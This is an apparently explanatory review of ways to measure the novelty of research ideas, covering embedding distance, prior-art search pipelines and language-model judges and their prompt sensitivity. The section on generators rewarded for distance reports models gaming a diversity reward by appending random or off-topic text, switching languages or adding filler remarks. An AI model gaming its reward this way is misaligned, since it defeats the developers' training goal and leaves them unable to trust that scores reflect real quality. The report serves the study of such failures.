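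One experiment used distance to the nearest text as a filter. An algorithm picked ten ideas from 60 candidates, each time taking the idea farthest from its closest match among 40 existing ideas and those already picked. The engineers rated the novelty of these ten at 2.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.37 for ideas chosen by the researchers' own method. Nobody rated a random selection, so the experiment cannot show whether filtering by distance beat chance, but 2.12 is low for ideas chosen as the most distant available.

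In the other experiment, the engineers saw an idea with two variants and said which variant was more similar to it. Ordinary embeddings agreed with the majority in 51 to 52 per cent of cases, about as often as a coin flip would. But when one variant kept the whole idea and the other changed only the implementation, the better embedding model picked the variant that the engineers had judged more similar just 3 per cent of the time. A plausible reason is that a language model asked to keep the whole idea can change only the wording, while one asked to change a component can leave the rest of the text as it was. The embedding would then score the reworded idea as less similar, which is the error that Frias found.

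The alternative that Yang and colleagues propose asks a language model to split each idea into purposes, mechanisms and implementations. It embeds the parts separately and adds up their similarities:

similarity = 0.2 × purpose + 0.4 × mechanism + 0.3 × implementation + 0.1 × links between the parts

This method agreed with the engineers 87 per cent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well it works, because the researchers built the variants by changing mechanisms, implementations and supporting parts, the same distinctions that the method encodes. Agreement was lowest, at 69 per cent, when two variants differed only in implementation. The method needs just one language-model call per idea, after which comparing any two ideas takes only arithmetic.

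### Length and elaboration

Creativity researchers encountered the problem of wording earlier, in tests that ask people for unusual uses of a common object. They score an answer by its *semantic distance*, the cosine distance between the embeddings of the object and the answer. For example, "shovel" and "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase" are 0.63 apart. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.20 between semantic distance and human ratings, compared with up to 0.81 for a language model trained on such ratings.

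Semantic distance can rise simply because an answer is longer. *S-DAT* (2025), which presents an automated creativity test, attributes this *elaboration bias* to older embeddings that give each word a fixed meaning. Adding details to a dull answer can thus raise its originality score.

Length can also have the opposite effect when both texts are long, such as an idea and an abstract. Averaging many word vectors cancels out what is peculiar to each word and leaves what all words share. Suppose the peculiar part of a typical word vector has nine times the squared length of the shared part. Two unrelated texts would then lie about 0.47 apart if each had ten words, and about 0.08 apart if each had 100. The effect is weaker in real texts because they repeat related words, but scores for texts of very different lengths are still not comparable. Modern embeddings do more than average words. In the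 tests by Frank and Afli, paraphrase did no harm on average in the one set of long texts, which run to 461 words, perhaps because a long text contains more clues to its subject.

Scorers trained on human ratings also have an elaboration bias. Domanti and colleagues collected 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, about three-quarters of them from ChatGPT-4o and the rest from students. Two such scorers and ChatGPT-4o rated the chatbot's answers as more original than those of the more creative half of the students, while human raters did the opposite. The researchers then cut every answer down to its core idea, a method from an earlier study that had, for example, removed the sand, pebbles and toothpick rake from a portable Zen garden made from a shoe. After the cut, all three automated scorers rated the more creative students higher, though for one of them the difference was not statistically significant.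 ChatGPT-4o's average rating of its own answers fell from 3.49 to 2.06 out of 5. Each scorer's own ratings determined which students counted as more creative, which favours that group, but this was true both before and after the cut, so it cannot explain the reversal.

### Training a retriever on rephrased ideas

Instead of correcting distances afterwards, developers can train the embedding model to ignore wording. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, had GPT-4o-mini write three kinds of unoriginal idea from published papers. Rephrased ideas keep the content and change the words, partial ideas keep only some of the content, and incremental ideas add a small extension or combine the paper with another. They then trained a *retriever*, an embedding model used for search, to place each synthetic idea g near its source s. For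 each pair, training reduces

loss = −log [ exp(cos(g, s) / τ) / sum of exp(cos(g, j) / τ) over all source papers j ]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is small only if g is much closer to its own source than to other papers. The following figures, for papers in computational linguistics, show how often the source was among the five papers nearest to the synthetic idea:

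| Synthetic idea | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Partial | 93.0% | 95.5% |
| Incremental | 34.0% | 40.8% |

Ordinary rephrasing was barely a problem to begin with. This is compatible with Frias's results, because the source only had to be closer than papers about other things, and no paper in the collection used nearly the same words to say the opposite. A rephrased idea would not necessarily get a novelty score near 0, because its source can be the nearest paper and still be some distance away.

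Most of the improvement came from incremental ideas, and even after training the retriever missed the source of about six in ten. Whether these ideas should count as unoriginal is also debatable. A model trained to treat every combination as a repeat of its sources would penalise the new connections that the fellowship panellists valued. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test ideas, so the retriever may have learned some patterns specific to that model's writing.

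Liu, Yang and colleagues also gave the retrieved papers to a language model, which helped to decide whether each of 100 ideas was novel. With the trained retriever, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent in computational linguistics and from 73 to 75 per cent in marketing. Across all three kinds of synthetic idea, the share whose source appeared in the top five results rose from 53 to 58 per cent. Because synthetic ideas made up half the test, finding those extra sources would explain only about 3 points of the 14-point gain in computational linguistics. The trained retriever may also have returned more useful papers for the genuine ideas, but with so small a test, chance could account for much of the remaining gain.

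### Generators rewarded for distance

A generator trained on a distance bonus can find weaknesses that no fixed set of paraphrases covers. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that received one reward for answering school mathematics problems correctly and another for responses whose embeddings differed from one another. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random or irrelevant text, which made the responses more diverse without risking the reward for correctness. The developers tried to reduce the bonus for irrelevant text by multiplying the bonus by the similarity between the response and the question, but the model then added random text on subjects superficially related to the question. The problem did not arise when a separate model judged the quality of the whole response.

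Rewarding unusual word sequences directly works no better. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the bonus depended on the number of distinct four-word sequences. Models working on math problems increased their bonus by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. They solved fewer problems on the first attempt than models trained without a diversity bonus. In a separate test of diversity, basing the bonus on a trained classifier that judged whether two responses meant the same thing led to more varied responses of similar quality.

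Some developers limit the bonus from the start. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), like *ExTra*, gives its bonus only for correct answers, so that varied mistakes are not rewarded. It also caps the bonus and shrinks it as training proceeds. Restricting the bonus to correct answers would not have stopped the model that added random text, since its answers were correct, but a cap would have limited the bonus it could get that way.

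A model can be trained for variety without ruining its output. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that the final model had the highest quality and the highest diversity reward of the four versions compared. Its developers noticed that training can shorten the stories, which by itself changes the scores, so they added a penalty to keep the average length close to the original model's.

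A research proposal has no answer key, so a bonus for distance cannot depend on the idea being correct. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* rewarded only novelty and following the required format. The novelty reward was all or nothing, so an idea that passed the threshold earned nothing extra for moving farther from the literature. But a well-formatted idea that passed because it was nonsense would have earned as much as a good one.

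## Checking for prior work by search

Unlike a distance score, a prior-art check usually has a language model read the idea alongside particular earlier papers, so it can recognise a match between texts that share a method but few words. For the reworded dropout proposal, a typical check would go like this:

1. A language model writes search queries, such as "randomly thinned networks during training".
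2. A search engine returns papers for each query, sometimes hundreds in total.
3. Software removes duplicates and papers published after the cutoff date, then sorts the rest so that the likeliest matches come first.
4. A language model compares the proposal with the papers at the top of the list.
5. The system reports "novel", "not novel" or a rating, ideally along with the paper that decided the matter.

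Errors accumulate across the steps. Suppose the search retrieves the dropout paper 70 per cent of the time, the sorting keeps it near the top in 80 per cent of those cases, and the model recognises it in 95 per cent of those. The check then catches the copy in 53 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95). A perfect model at the comparison step would raise this only to 56 per cent.

Comparing an idea with more papers reduces the chance of missing prior work but increases the chance of a false match. If the model falsely matches 1 per cent of unrelated papers, and one match is enough to reject an idea, a novel idea will be rejected about 10 per cent of the time when compared with 10 papers and 26 per cent when compared with 30, assuming the errors are independent.

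### The AI Scientist's repeated search

*The AI Scientist* (2024) gives the prompt for the novelty check in the system of the same name, built by Sakana.ai. In each round, the model receives the idea and the results of its last query. It then either writes another query or ends the search by declaring the idea novel or not novel. Each query returns up to ten papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, with their abstracts and citation counts. The system doesn't sort the results further, so the model receives only the papers that the search engine ranks highest.

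According to the prompt, a query works best if the model can recall the exact name of the paper or its authors. This advice suits famous work but does little for papers that are obscure or appeared after the model's training, which are the ones where a search is most useful.

The best-known failure of this check dates from early 2025. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system with GPT-4o on energy-efficient recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They supplied two ideas, the system generated ten more, and the check labelled all twelve novel. One of the ten was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, a batch of examples at a time. Micro-batching, which uses very small batches, was already a known technique. Adaptive learning rates, hybrid matrix factorization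 and e-fold cross-validation, also on the list, were established too.

Beel and colleagues suspect that the system relied on matching keywords. Keyword matching cannot fully explain the failure, because papers on e-fold cross-validation were on Semantic Scholar under exactly that name. A search for the idea's title should have found them, so the model either wrote a poor query or ignored the results. The test covered only one field, and in earlier trials the check had occasionally rejected an idea. Some of the 12 ideas may have been new to recommender systems, though not to computer science.

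The result comes from one early pipeline running on GPT-4o. When Liu and colleagues ran the same loop in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it erred in the other direction, rejecting about half of a set of ideas that later papers at least partly carried out. Some of these rejections may be searches that reached the ten-round limit without a decision.

### Sources that only experts found

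Copying is harder to detect when the source is hidden. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for similarities with existing work, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to rate such documents for novelty and feasibility. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24 per cent) either paraphrased earlier work, matching its method point by point, or borrowed significantly from it. The documents did not credit these sources, and built-in plagiarism detectors had missed the copying. In controlled experiments, automated detectors also did poorly on ideas that a language model had deliberately plagiarised.

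With only 50 documents, the underlying share could plausibly be between 14 and 37 per cent. The experts may have missed some sources, which would make the true figure higher. But "significantly borrowed" is a matter of degree, and people told to look for overlap will probably report more of it than people asked for a general rating.

### Sorting papers by facet

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) cite both of these studies in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* as reasons to build a better check. Their Idea Novelty Checker widens the search by having a language model write likely paper titles as well as keywords, and by using the whole idea as a query for passages of about 500 words inside papers. An embedding model then keeps the 100 papers most similar to the idea.

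A language model next ranks these papers by how well they match the idea's *facets*: its field of application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. Papers that match every facet come first, followed by those that share the field and purpose. The top ten go to the final comparison, along with 15 examples that experts have labelled and explained.

The checker defines novelty broadly. An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one facet, combines facets in a unique way, or applies them in a new field. The reworded dropout proposal would fail this test, but the extended one would pass, as would plain dropout in a field where nobody had used it.

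To validate the checker, two of the researchers labelled ideas themselves. At first they often drew on their own knowledge of the field, because the ten papers were not enough to settle the matter. For the final labels they judged each idea only against the papers supplied. Their agreement, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, was 0.68. This statistic corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

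so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The researchers agreed on 67 ideas and kept 32 of them for testing. The checker's kappa with the labels was 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the prompt that Si, Yang and Hashimoto used in their pipeline. Shahid and colleagues report this as about 13 per cent higher agreement, since 0.59 / 0.52 is 1.13. The checker was correct on 26 of the 32 ideas (81 per cent) and the other prompt on 25 (78 per cent), so the reported improvement amounts to one more correct answer. The AI Scientist's prompt had a kappa of only 0.05, at least partly because it reached no decision on 18 of the ideas and defaulted to "not novel".

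Every prompt in this comparison received the same ten papers for each idea, so the comparison doesn't measure search quality. It also favours the new checker, because the same people labelled the test ideas and the checker's examples, and many of the ideas in both groups came from the same generator.

A separate experiment did vary the search. It used 58 ideas that were not novel, 45 of them from published papers on language technology:

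| Method of choosing the ten papers | Ideas recognised as not novel |
|---|---|
| Full system, sorting by facet | 52 of 58 |
| Same search, sorting by general relevance | 8 of 58 |
| Same search, sorting by embedding only | 6 of 58 |
| Passage search only | 5 of 58 |
| Keyword search only | 3 of 58 |

The drop from 52 to 8 is surprising because the first two methods shared eight of their ten papers on average. Sorting by facet can explain the drop only if the two papers that differed nearly always included the decisive one. The experiment also contained no novel ideas, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 58.

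### Rating a paper by its neighbours

Some systems use search results as background for a novelty rating rather than looking for a match. One is RAG-Novelty, which Lin, Peng and Fang (2024) present in *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means adding search results to a language model's prompt. RAG-Novelty uses the new paper's abstract to search 12,000 papers per field, 500 from each year between 2000 and 2023. The model receives the nearest papers and rates the new one's novelty from 0 to 10. Its instructions are to average the retrieved papers' publication dates and treat a later average as a sign of novelty.

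In a large field, 500 papers a year is a small sample, so it will usually miss the paper that anticipates an idea. If that paper is included and recent, its date counts in the idea's favour. A copy of last year's work could therefore score higher because the search found the original.

Lin and colleagues tested RAG-Novelty on 15,000 pairs of papers from six fields, with publication dates two to ten years apart, and assumed that the newer paper in each pair was the more novel. It picked the newer paper 72 per cent of the time in computer science, 73 per cent in quantitative finance and 58 per cent in mathematics. The best method without search, a majority vote over ten answers from the same model, reached 66, 60 and 57 per cent in the same three fields.

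The prompt and the labels are both based on the assumption that later papers are more novel, so a routine paper from 2023 counts as more novel than the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Much of the gain may therefore show only that the neighbours' dates help a model guess when a paper appeared. Liu and Zhai found that adding an exact copy of the paper to the pool usually didn't lower the rating.

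### Checking one claim at a time

*NovAScore* (Ai, Gong and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to split a text into separate claims, which suits partly new ideas such as the extended dropout proposal. For each claim, the system retrieves up to five earlier claims with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. A language model then judges whether the earlier claims *entail* the one being checked, meaning that someone who read them would conclude that it is most likely true. If not, the claim counts as new.

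The overall score gives less weight to minor claims:

score = (sum of the weights of the new claims) / (number of claims)

Main claims, which are those that appear in an automatic summary of the text, have a weight of 1. With the settings used for one of the test collections, minor claims have a weight of (p − 0.5)³ + 0.7, capped at 1, where p is the share of claims that appear in the summary. If a text makes five claims and two are in the summary, each minor claim has a weight of 0.699. If one main claim and two minor ones are new, the score is (1 + 2 × 0.699) / 5 = 0.48. The extended dropout proposal, with one old main claim and one new one, would score 0.5.

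The method gives no credit for bringing known claims together. If five earlier texts each contain one of a paper's five claims, the paper scores 0, even if nobody had seen how the claims fit together. The similarity threshold can also make the score too high, because a disguised claim whose source falls below 0.6 counts as new without any comparison.

Ai and colleagues validated NovAScore on news articles. On 500 articles from each of two public collections, its scores correlated with human labels at 0.63 and 0.48. For another 32 articles, two people labelled every claim, and the entailment test matched their labels 94 per cent of the time. Article scores based on the human labels correlated with the automatic scores at 0.92, or 0.84 when both accounted for the importance of claims. Both sets of scores used the claims that GPT-4o had extracted, so these figures do not reflect anything it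 left out. News is also easier than research, because two reports of the same event share names, places and figures, while a disguised research idea may share hardly any terms with its source.

ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, applies the same approach to research proposals. It sorts claims into problems, methods, resources and results, and compares each claim only with earlier claims of the same kind. One language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A stronger model then uses all the matches to judge whether any single paper already has both the proposal's core problem and its core approach, so one familiar claim is not enough to reject a proposal.

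ClaimNov also computes a numerical score, which is less reliable than the verdict. It averages the coverage ratings e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, from the best match down, and halves the weight each time:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

If one of ten earlier claims completely covers the new claim (a rating of 1) and the other nine are unrelated (0), the coverage is only about 0.5. So a claim that someone has already published in full can get about half the maximum novelty score.

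### Evidence a reader can check

A novelty verdict is more useful if readers can see the evidence for it. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must quote its evidence. A language model identifies a paper's main task and up to three claimed contributions. For the task and each contribution, it writes three search queries, one in the paper's own terms and two in other terms. In one example, 12 queries returned 2,328 results, which filtering reduced to 73 papers.

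The model then compares the full text of each paper retrieved for the contributions with the paper under review, and labels each contribution "can refute", "cannot refute" or "unclear". A "can refute" label requires matching quotations from both papers. A separate program searches the texts for the quotations and changes the label to "cannot refute" if it can't find them. This protects against invented evidence, although a genuine quotation may still not support the conclusion. The system does not analyse figures and handles equations poorly, so it can miss a match that depends on either.

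The developers have done little validation themselves. They ran the system on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and their preliminary analysis suggests that it finds relevant work that authors may have overlooked. They had not yet compared its judgements with those of experts. In a small outside test, Liu and Zhai found that it correctly identified nearly all the copies and paraphrases they planted.

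### What an empty search shows

An idea is novel only if no earlier text contains it. A search can disprove novelty by finding one such text, but a search that finds none may have missed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore label a contribution "cannot refute" when their comparison finds no earlier work that refutes its novelty, and they warn against reading this label as confirmation that the contribution is novel.

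How much an empty search is worth depends on how often the check finds prior work that exists. Call this rate r, and let s be the share of stale ideas among those checked. If the check never reports a false match, then after an empty search

chance that the idea is stale = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)]

Suppose half of the ideas are stale, and let r be the chance that a search finds the prior work for a stale idea. An empty search lowers the chance that an idea is stale from 50 per cent to 9 per cent if r is 0.9, to 33 per cent if r is 0.5, and only to 47 per cent if r is 0.1. The value of r also varies from idea to idea. It may be high for a lightly edited abstract and very low for a method borrowed from another discipline, so a checker's record on the first is little help in interpreting an empty search for the second.

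Both a reported match and an empty result can be wrong. A reader can check a match by opening the cited paper, but can check an empty result only by searching again.

Developers still have to decide what to do when the evidence doesn't settle whether an idea is new, and the right choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Zhang and colleagues would rather miss prior work than wrongly accuse an author of repeating it. A laboratory about to spend a large sum on an experiment might prefer the opposite. Existing pipelines also differ. According to Liu and colleagues, the AI Scientist rejects an idea if it reaches no decision, while CoI-Agent passes an idea if its search returns nothing.

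### How new terms hide an old idea

A search can miss prior work when an existing idea is given a new name. If a proposal calls dropout "stochastic cohort silencing", its own terms make poor queries because papers on dropout do not use that phrase. A model that understands the phrase can search for "dropout", but it has then already recognised the idea the search was supposed to find. Queries in alternative terminology, like those in OpenNovelty, help only if at least one uses the original field's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that authors could weaken the search by using vague terms or leaving out connections to earlier work.

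If the search finds the source, it may be one of several hundred papers. The Idea Novelty Checker passes only ten to the final comparison, and it makes the first cut using embeddings, which are highly sensitive to wording. A proposal worded in terms of cohorts and brittle partnerships may bring up papers on teamwork or social networks, which can push the dropout paper down the list.

When comparing a proposal with prior work, a model may misclassify new vocabulary as a new purpose or mechanism. A broad definition of novelty makes the check even easier to evade. If a new field of application counts as novel, a generator can pass by moving an old method to an unfamiliar setting, even if the model makes no error.

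Current models seem to handle the comparison fairly well. Liu and colleagues placed the source of each disguised proposal in a pool of at most 20 papers, and several checks, including ClaimNov, recognised more than 90 per cent of the disguises. In ordinary use, the search has to find the source among millions of papers. The queries and the sorting are therefore probably the weaker steps, but this experiment could not measure how often they fail.

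### Russell's clock and Gettier's cases

Philosophers have had decades to look for forerunners of Edmund Gettier's "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?" (1963), and they still disagree about whether the best-known candidate counts. Gettier argued that a person can have a justified true belief and still lack knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief was justified, but it was true only by luck.

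Bertrand Russell had described something similar in *Human Knowledge: Its Scope and Limits* (1948). A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is working, just when it shows the right time. He forms a true belief about the time, but Russell denies that he has knowledge.

The obvious queries for a prior-art check on Gettier's paper in 1963 would be "justified true belief" and "conditions for knowledge". Russell's clock example is a brief remark in a long book and does not use the first phrase. A search of titles and summaries might return the book but would not show the example. A search of passages could find it, because Russell is discussing true beliefs that are not knowledge, but only if someone had added the book to the index.

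Sorting by similarity would probably put A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm first. Gettier quotes their definitions of knowledge to argue against them, so their wording is very close to his. Sorting by purpose and mechanism would give Russell a better chance, since he and Gettier both use a lucky true belief to show that something falls short of knowledge.

The result of the comparison would depend on which claim the checker took from Gettier's paper:

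| Claim | Is it in Russell's passage? |
|---|---|
| A true belief may fail to be knowledge because it is true by luck | Yes |
| A justified true belief may fail to be knowledge | Only if the man was justified in trusting the clock, which Russell does not say |
| The definition of knowledge as justified true belief is wrong | No |

Those who see Russell as a forerunner can reply that people normally have good reason to trust a clock, so the missing premise is small and the example has everything a Gettier case needs. Those who disagree can argue that Gettier was the first to see what the example could refute. Russell used it to show that true belief alone is not knowledge, an old point that a lucky guess would have illustrated equally well. He did go on to deny that adding "sound evidence" gives a complete account of knowledge, but he argued this without the clock, on the grounds that the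 evidence must itself be known, which leads to a circle or an endless regress.

A yes-or-no verdict would hide this disagreement, whereas a checker that printed the clock passage next to Gettier's claim would let readers judge for themselves. But the pair would be a poor test of today's language models, because philosophers have discussed the two examples together so often that a model has probably learned the connection from them. A checker in 1963 could not have relied on those discussions.

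## Asking a language model how original an idea is

The simplest way to score novelty is to ask a language model without searching for earlier work. The prompt fits on a page, and a verdict can cost less than a cent. Unless the developers supply earlier papers, the model can compare the idea only with what it learned in training. The developers also have to choose what kind of answer to request, how to word the request and how many answers to combine. Changing a single sentence of the prompt can alter more than half of the verdicts.

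### Scores, verdicts and comparisons

A *rubric* is a scale with a description of each level, and the judge returns the level that best fits the idea. On Schopf and Färber's five-point rubric, 1 means every aspect of the idea already exists and 2 means it is only a minor variation on earlier work. Judges tend to avoid the ends of such scales. The layout of a rubric can also affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings of chatbot answers and summaries with the criteria in a fixed order and in a balanced order. Even for the judge with the least positional bias, the top-ranked candidate changed in 21 to 38 per cent of cases.

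Whoever asks for a yes-or-no verdict has to decide how original an idea must be to pass. A low threshold accepts anything that differs from earlier work, while a high one might require the originality expected at a leading conference. An idea just below the threshold gets the same verdict as an outright copy.

Pairwise judging does not require a threshold for novelty. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found that models predicted papers' review scores poorly but did better at comparing papers. Given one accepted and one rejected ICLR paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4 per cent of the time. But the idea that wins a comparison may not be new, since a judge given the copied and the reworded dropout proposals would still have to pick one. *LigBench* therefore uses comparisons to judge other qualities and checks novelty against the literature.

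The order of the two ideas can also decide the outcome. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order in 1,120 pairs of answers. The verdicts were inconsistent in 25 per cent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 per cent for a small Qwen model and 76 per cent for a small Llama model. Careful developers therefore ask about each pair in both orders. An inconsistent verdict often indicates that the two items are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had compared for readability and found that order affected mostly close pairs.

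Developers often take a majority vote over several answers. If each answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong less often:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Answers from one model are not independent, however, because a gap in its knowledge affects all of them. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge 20 solutions to practical problems three times each. It gave the same verdict all three times in only 40 per cent of cases, and more than half of those verdicts were wrong. Voting would make such a judge more consistent but not much more accurate.

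### From comparisons to a ranking

Comparing every idea with every other one quickly becomes expensive, since 200 ideas form 19,900 pairs. A *Swiss-system tournament*, a format borrowed from chess, needs far fewer comparisons:

1. Every idea starts with zero points, and the software pairs the ideas arbitrarily.
2. The judge picks the more novel idea in each pair, and the winner gets a point.
3. The software pairs ideas with similar totals, and the judge compares them again.
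4. After a set number of rounds, the software ranks the ideas by their points.

Si and colleagues use five rounds, which takes 500 comparisons for 200 ideas. They tested the method on about 1,200 ICLR submissions, asking the judge which paper in each pair the conference had accepted. After one round, the ten highest-ranked papers had an average review score 0.56 points above that of the ten lowest-ranked. After five rounds, the gap was 1.73. A small gap is expected after one round, because about 600 papers share the top score and any ten of them could come first. Even after five rounds, about 38 papers would have a perfect record. The researchers chose five rounds because that gave the largest gap (it fell to 1.30 after six), so 1.73 is probably a little optimistic. The gap also measures how well the judge predicts overall quality, not novelty.

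With only a few competitors, a full round of comparisons is affordable. *Chain of Ideas* (2024), which introduced CoI-Agent, compares every pair of idea generators on each topic, in both orders, and converts the results into Elo ratings. Under the Elo system, also from chess, the expected share of wins for generator A against generator B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

so a lead of 70 points corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of comparisons.

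A judge might favour its own ideas. *Reconstruction* (2026) describes a tournament in which four models each submit a hypothesis and none votes in a match that includes its own. The other two models each vote twice, once for each order of presenting the hypotheses, which gives four votes per match. The tournament follows Swiss rules, but with four entrants and three rounds without rematches, every hypothesis meets every other one.

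### What goes into the prompt

A typical prompt gives the judge a role, the idea, a definition of novelty or a rubric, and a format for the answer. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* tells the judge to act as an expert researcher and requires two to four sentences of reasoning and a whole number from 1 to 5.

Lu and colleagues got the best results by having the judge first write down strengths and weaknesses and then score several separate qualities. Adding one or two examples of creative and uncreative work did not help. They also stated in the prompt that the conference accepts only 20 to 30 per cent of papers. In one case the judge cited the low acceptance rate when it lowered a paper's overall score from 7 to 6. The acceptance rate gives no information about the paper, so two developers who mention different rates could get different scores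 for the same idea.

In the same study, asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" led to contradictory verdicts on about 20 per cent of solutions. These were solutions to everyday problems, not research ideas.

### Testing one choice at a time

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), Noy Sternlicht and colleagues tested such choices on research ideas. They took their labels from the text of ICLR 2026 reviews. A language model extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with its reading of 47 of 50 passages.

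A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. The researchers reversed every condition for the less novel group, which therefore consisted of rejected papers from the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The strict conditions make the cases clear-cut, but they also tie novelty to quality, so a judge that merely recognised good papers would do well on this test.

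A second test replaced the less novel papers with 154 ideas generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each idea, Claude received only the name of a research area, such as "generative models", and had one attempt with no access to the literature. The researchers removed experimental results from the human abstracts because the generated ideas had none.

The judges were three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI. All six finished training before the submission deadline, so they could not have learned what the reviewers said. For the same reason, none of them is among the newest models.

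In the standard setup, the judge received a detailed definition of novelty, used high reasoning effort and did not search. A verdict on one idea was the majority of three answers. A verdict on a pair combined six answers, three in each order, and a 3–3 split counted as a tie. With this setup, the judges were right on 74 to 84 per cent of the pairs of human papers, counting ties as wrong, and on 40 to 86 per cent of the pairs with a generated idea. The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time.

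### One sentence about reviewers

Two of the alternative prompts were very short. One stated that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which one they had judged novel. The other left out the statement about reviewers, along with the word "judged", and asked which idea was novel. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on pairs of a human and a generated idea, with ties counted as wrong:

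| Judge | Standard prompt | Short, with reviewers | Short, without reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Deleting the sentence about reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8 per cent of the pairs. Without the sentence, it picked the generated idea more often than the human one. The other judges also did worse, but GPT-5.2 lost only 6 points.

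The sentence may have changed the task by prompting the judge to look for an idea that had convinced reviewers. The judge could then pick the one that resembled an accepted paper, and only one idea in each of these pairs came from a paper. When both ideas came from human papers, the sentence did not consistently improve on the standard prompt. Writing style alone does not explain the effect. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short research plan, GPT-5.4 scored 90.3 per cent with the sentence and 22.1 per cent without it. But a plan's content can still reveal its source, for example by being vague.

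Other edits helped some judges and hurt others. The standard prompt contains warnings, such as one against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods. The researchers deleted these warnings and had the judges assess ideas, half of which were generated, one at a time. Macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 12.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.9 for GPT-5.4, but fell by 8.2 for Claude Opus 4.5.

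One likely reason is that some judges were stricter than others to begin with. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4, with the warnings in place, passed none of the 154 generated ideas and only 70 of the 154 novel papers. Removing a warning could help a judge this strict but make an already lenient one worse. Strictness matters much less when a judge compares two ideas, because it has to choose one anyway. In these comparisons, deleting the warnings lowered all six judges' scores on pairs with a generated idea, by 5 to 13 points when ties count as half right. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas may more often be combinations of the kind the warnings describe.

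A prompt that works with one model may therefore work badly with its successor. Testing the prompt on human papers is not enough either. On pairs of human papers, GPT-5.4 lost only 7 points when the sentence about reviewers was deleted, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 21, so GPT-5.4 looked like the more robust judge.

### What a tie means

A 3–3 split can mean that the judge rated two ideas equally novel, but it could also come from a judge that always picked whichever idea came first. When the researchers collected only two answers per pair, one in each order, a tie meant that the judge had picked a different idea each time. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 6.5 per cent of pairs with a generated idea, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it on 53.9 per cent.

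The number of ties also depends on the prompt. With six answers per pair, Claude Opus 4.6 tied on 3 per cent of the pairs with a generated idea under the standard prompt, and on 27 per cent under the short prompt without reviewers. Whether a judge appears to do better than a coin flip can depend on how the evaluator counts ties. Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy is 39.6 per cent if ties count as wrong and 57.1 per cent if they count as half right.

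### More papers and more reasoning

Because novelty depends on earlier work, Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five related abstracts per idea, all from before March 2025 to exclude early versions of the judged papers. Most judges gained little or nothing. The largest gain was 16 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on pairs with a generated idea. A better search did not help much either. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited searches of arXiv, reached a macro-F1 of 78 on single ideas, 11 points below the older Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

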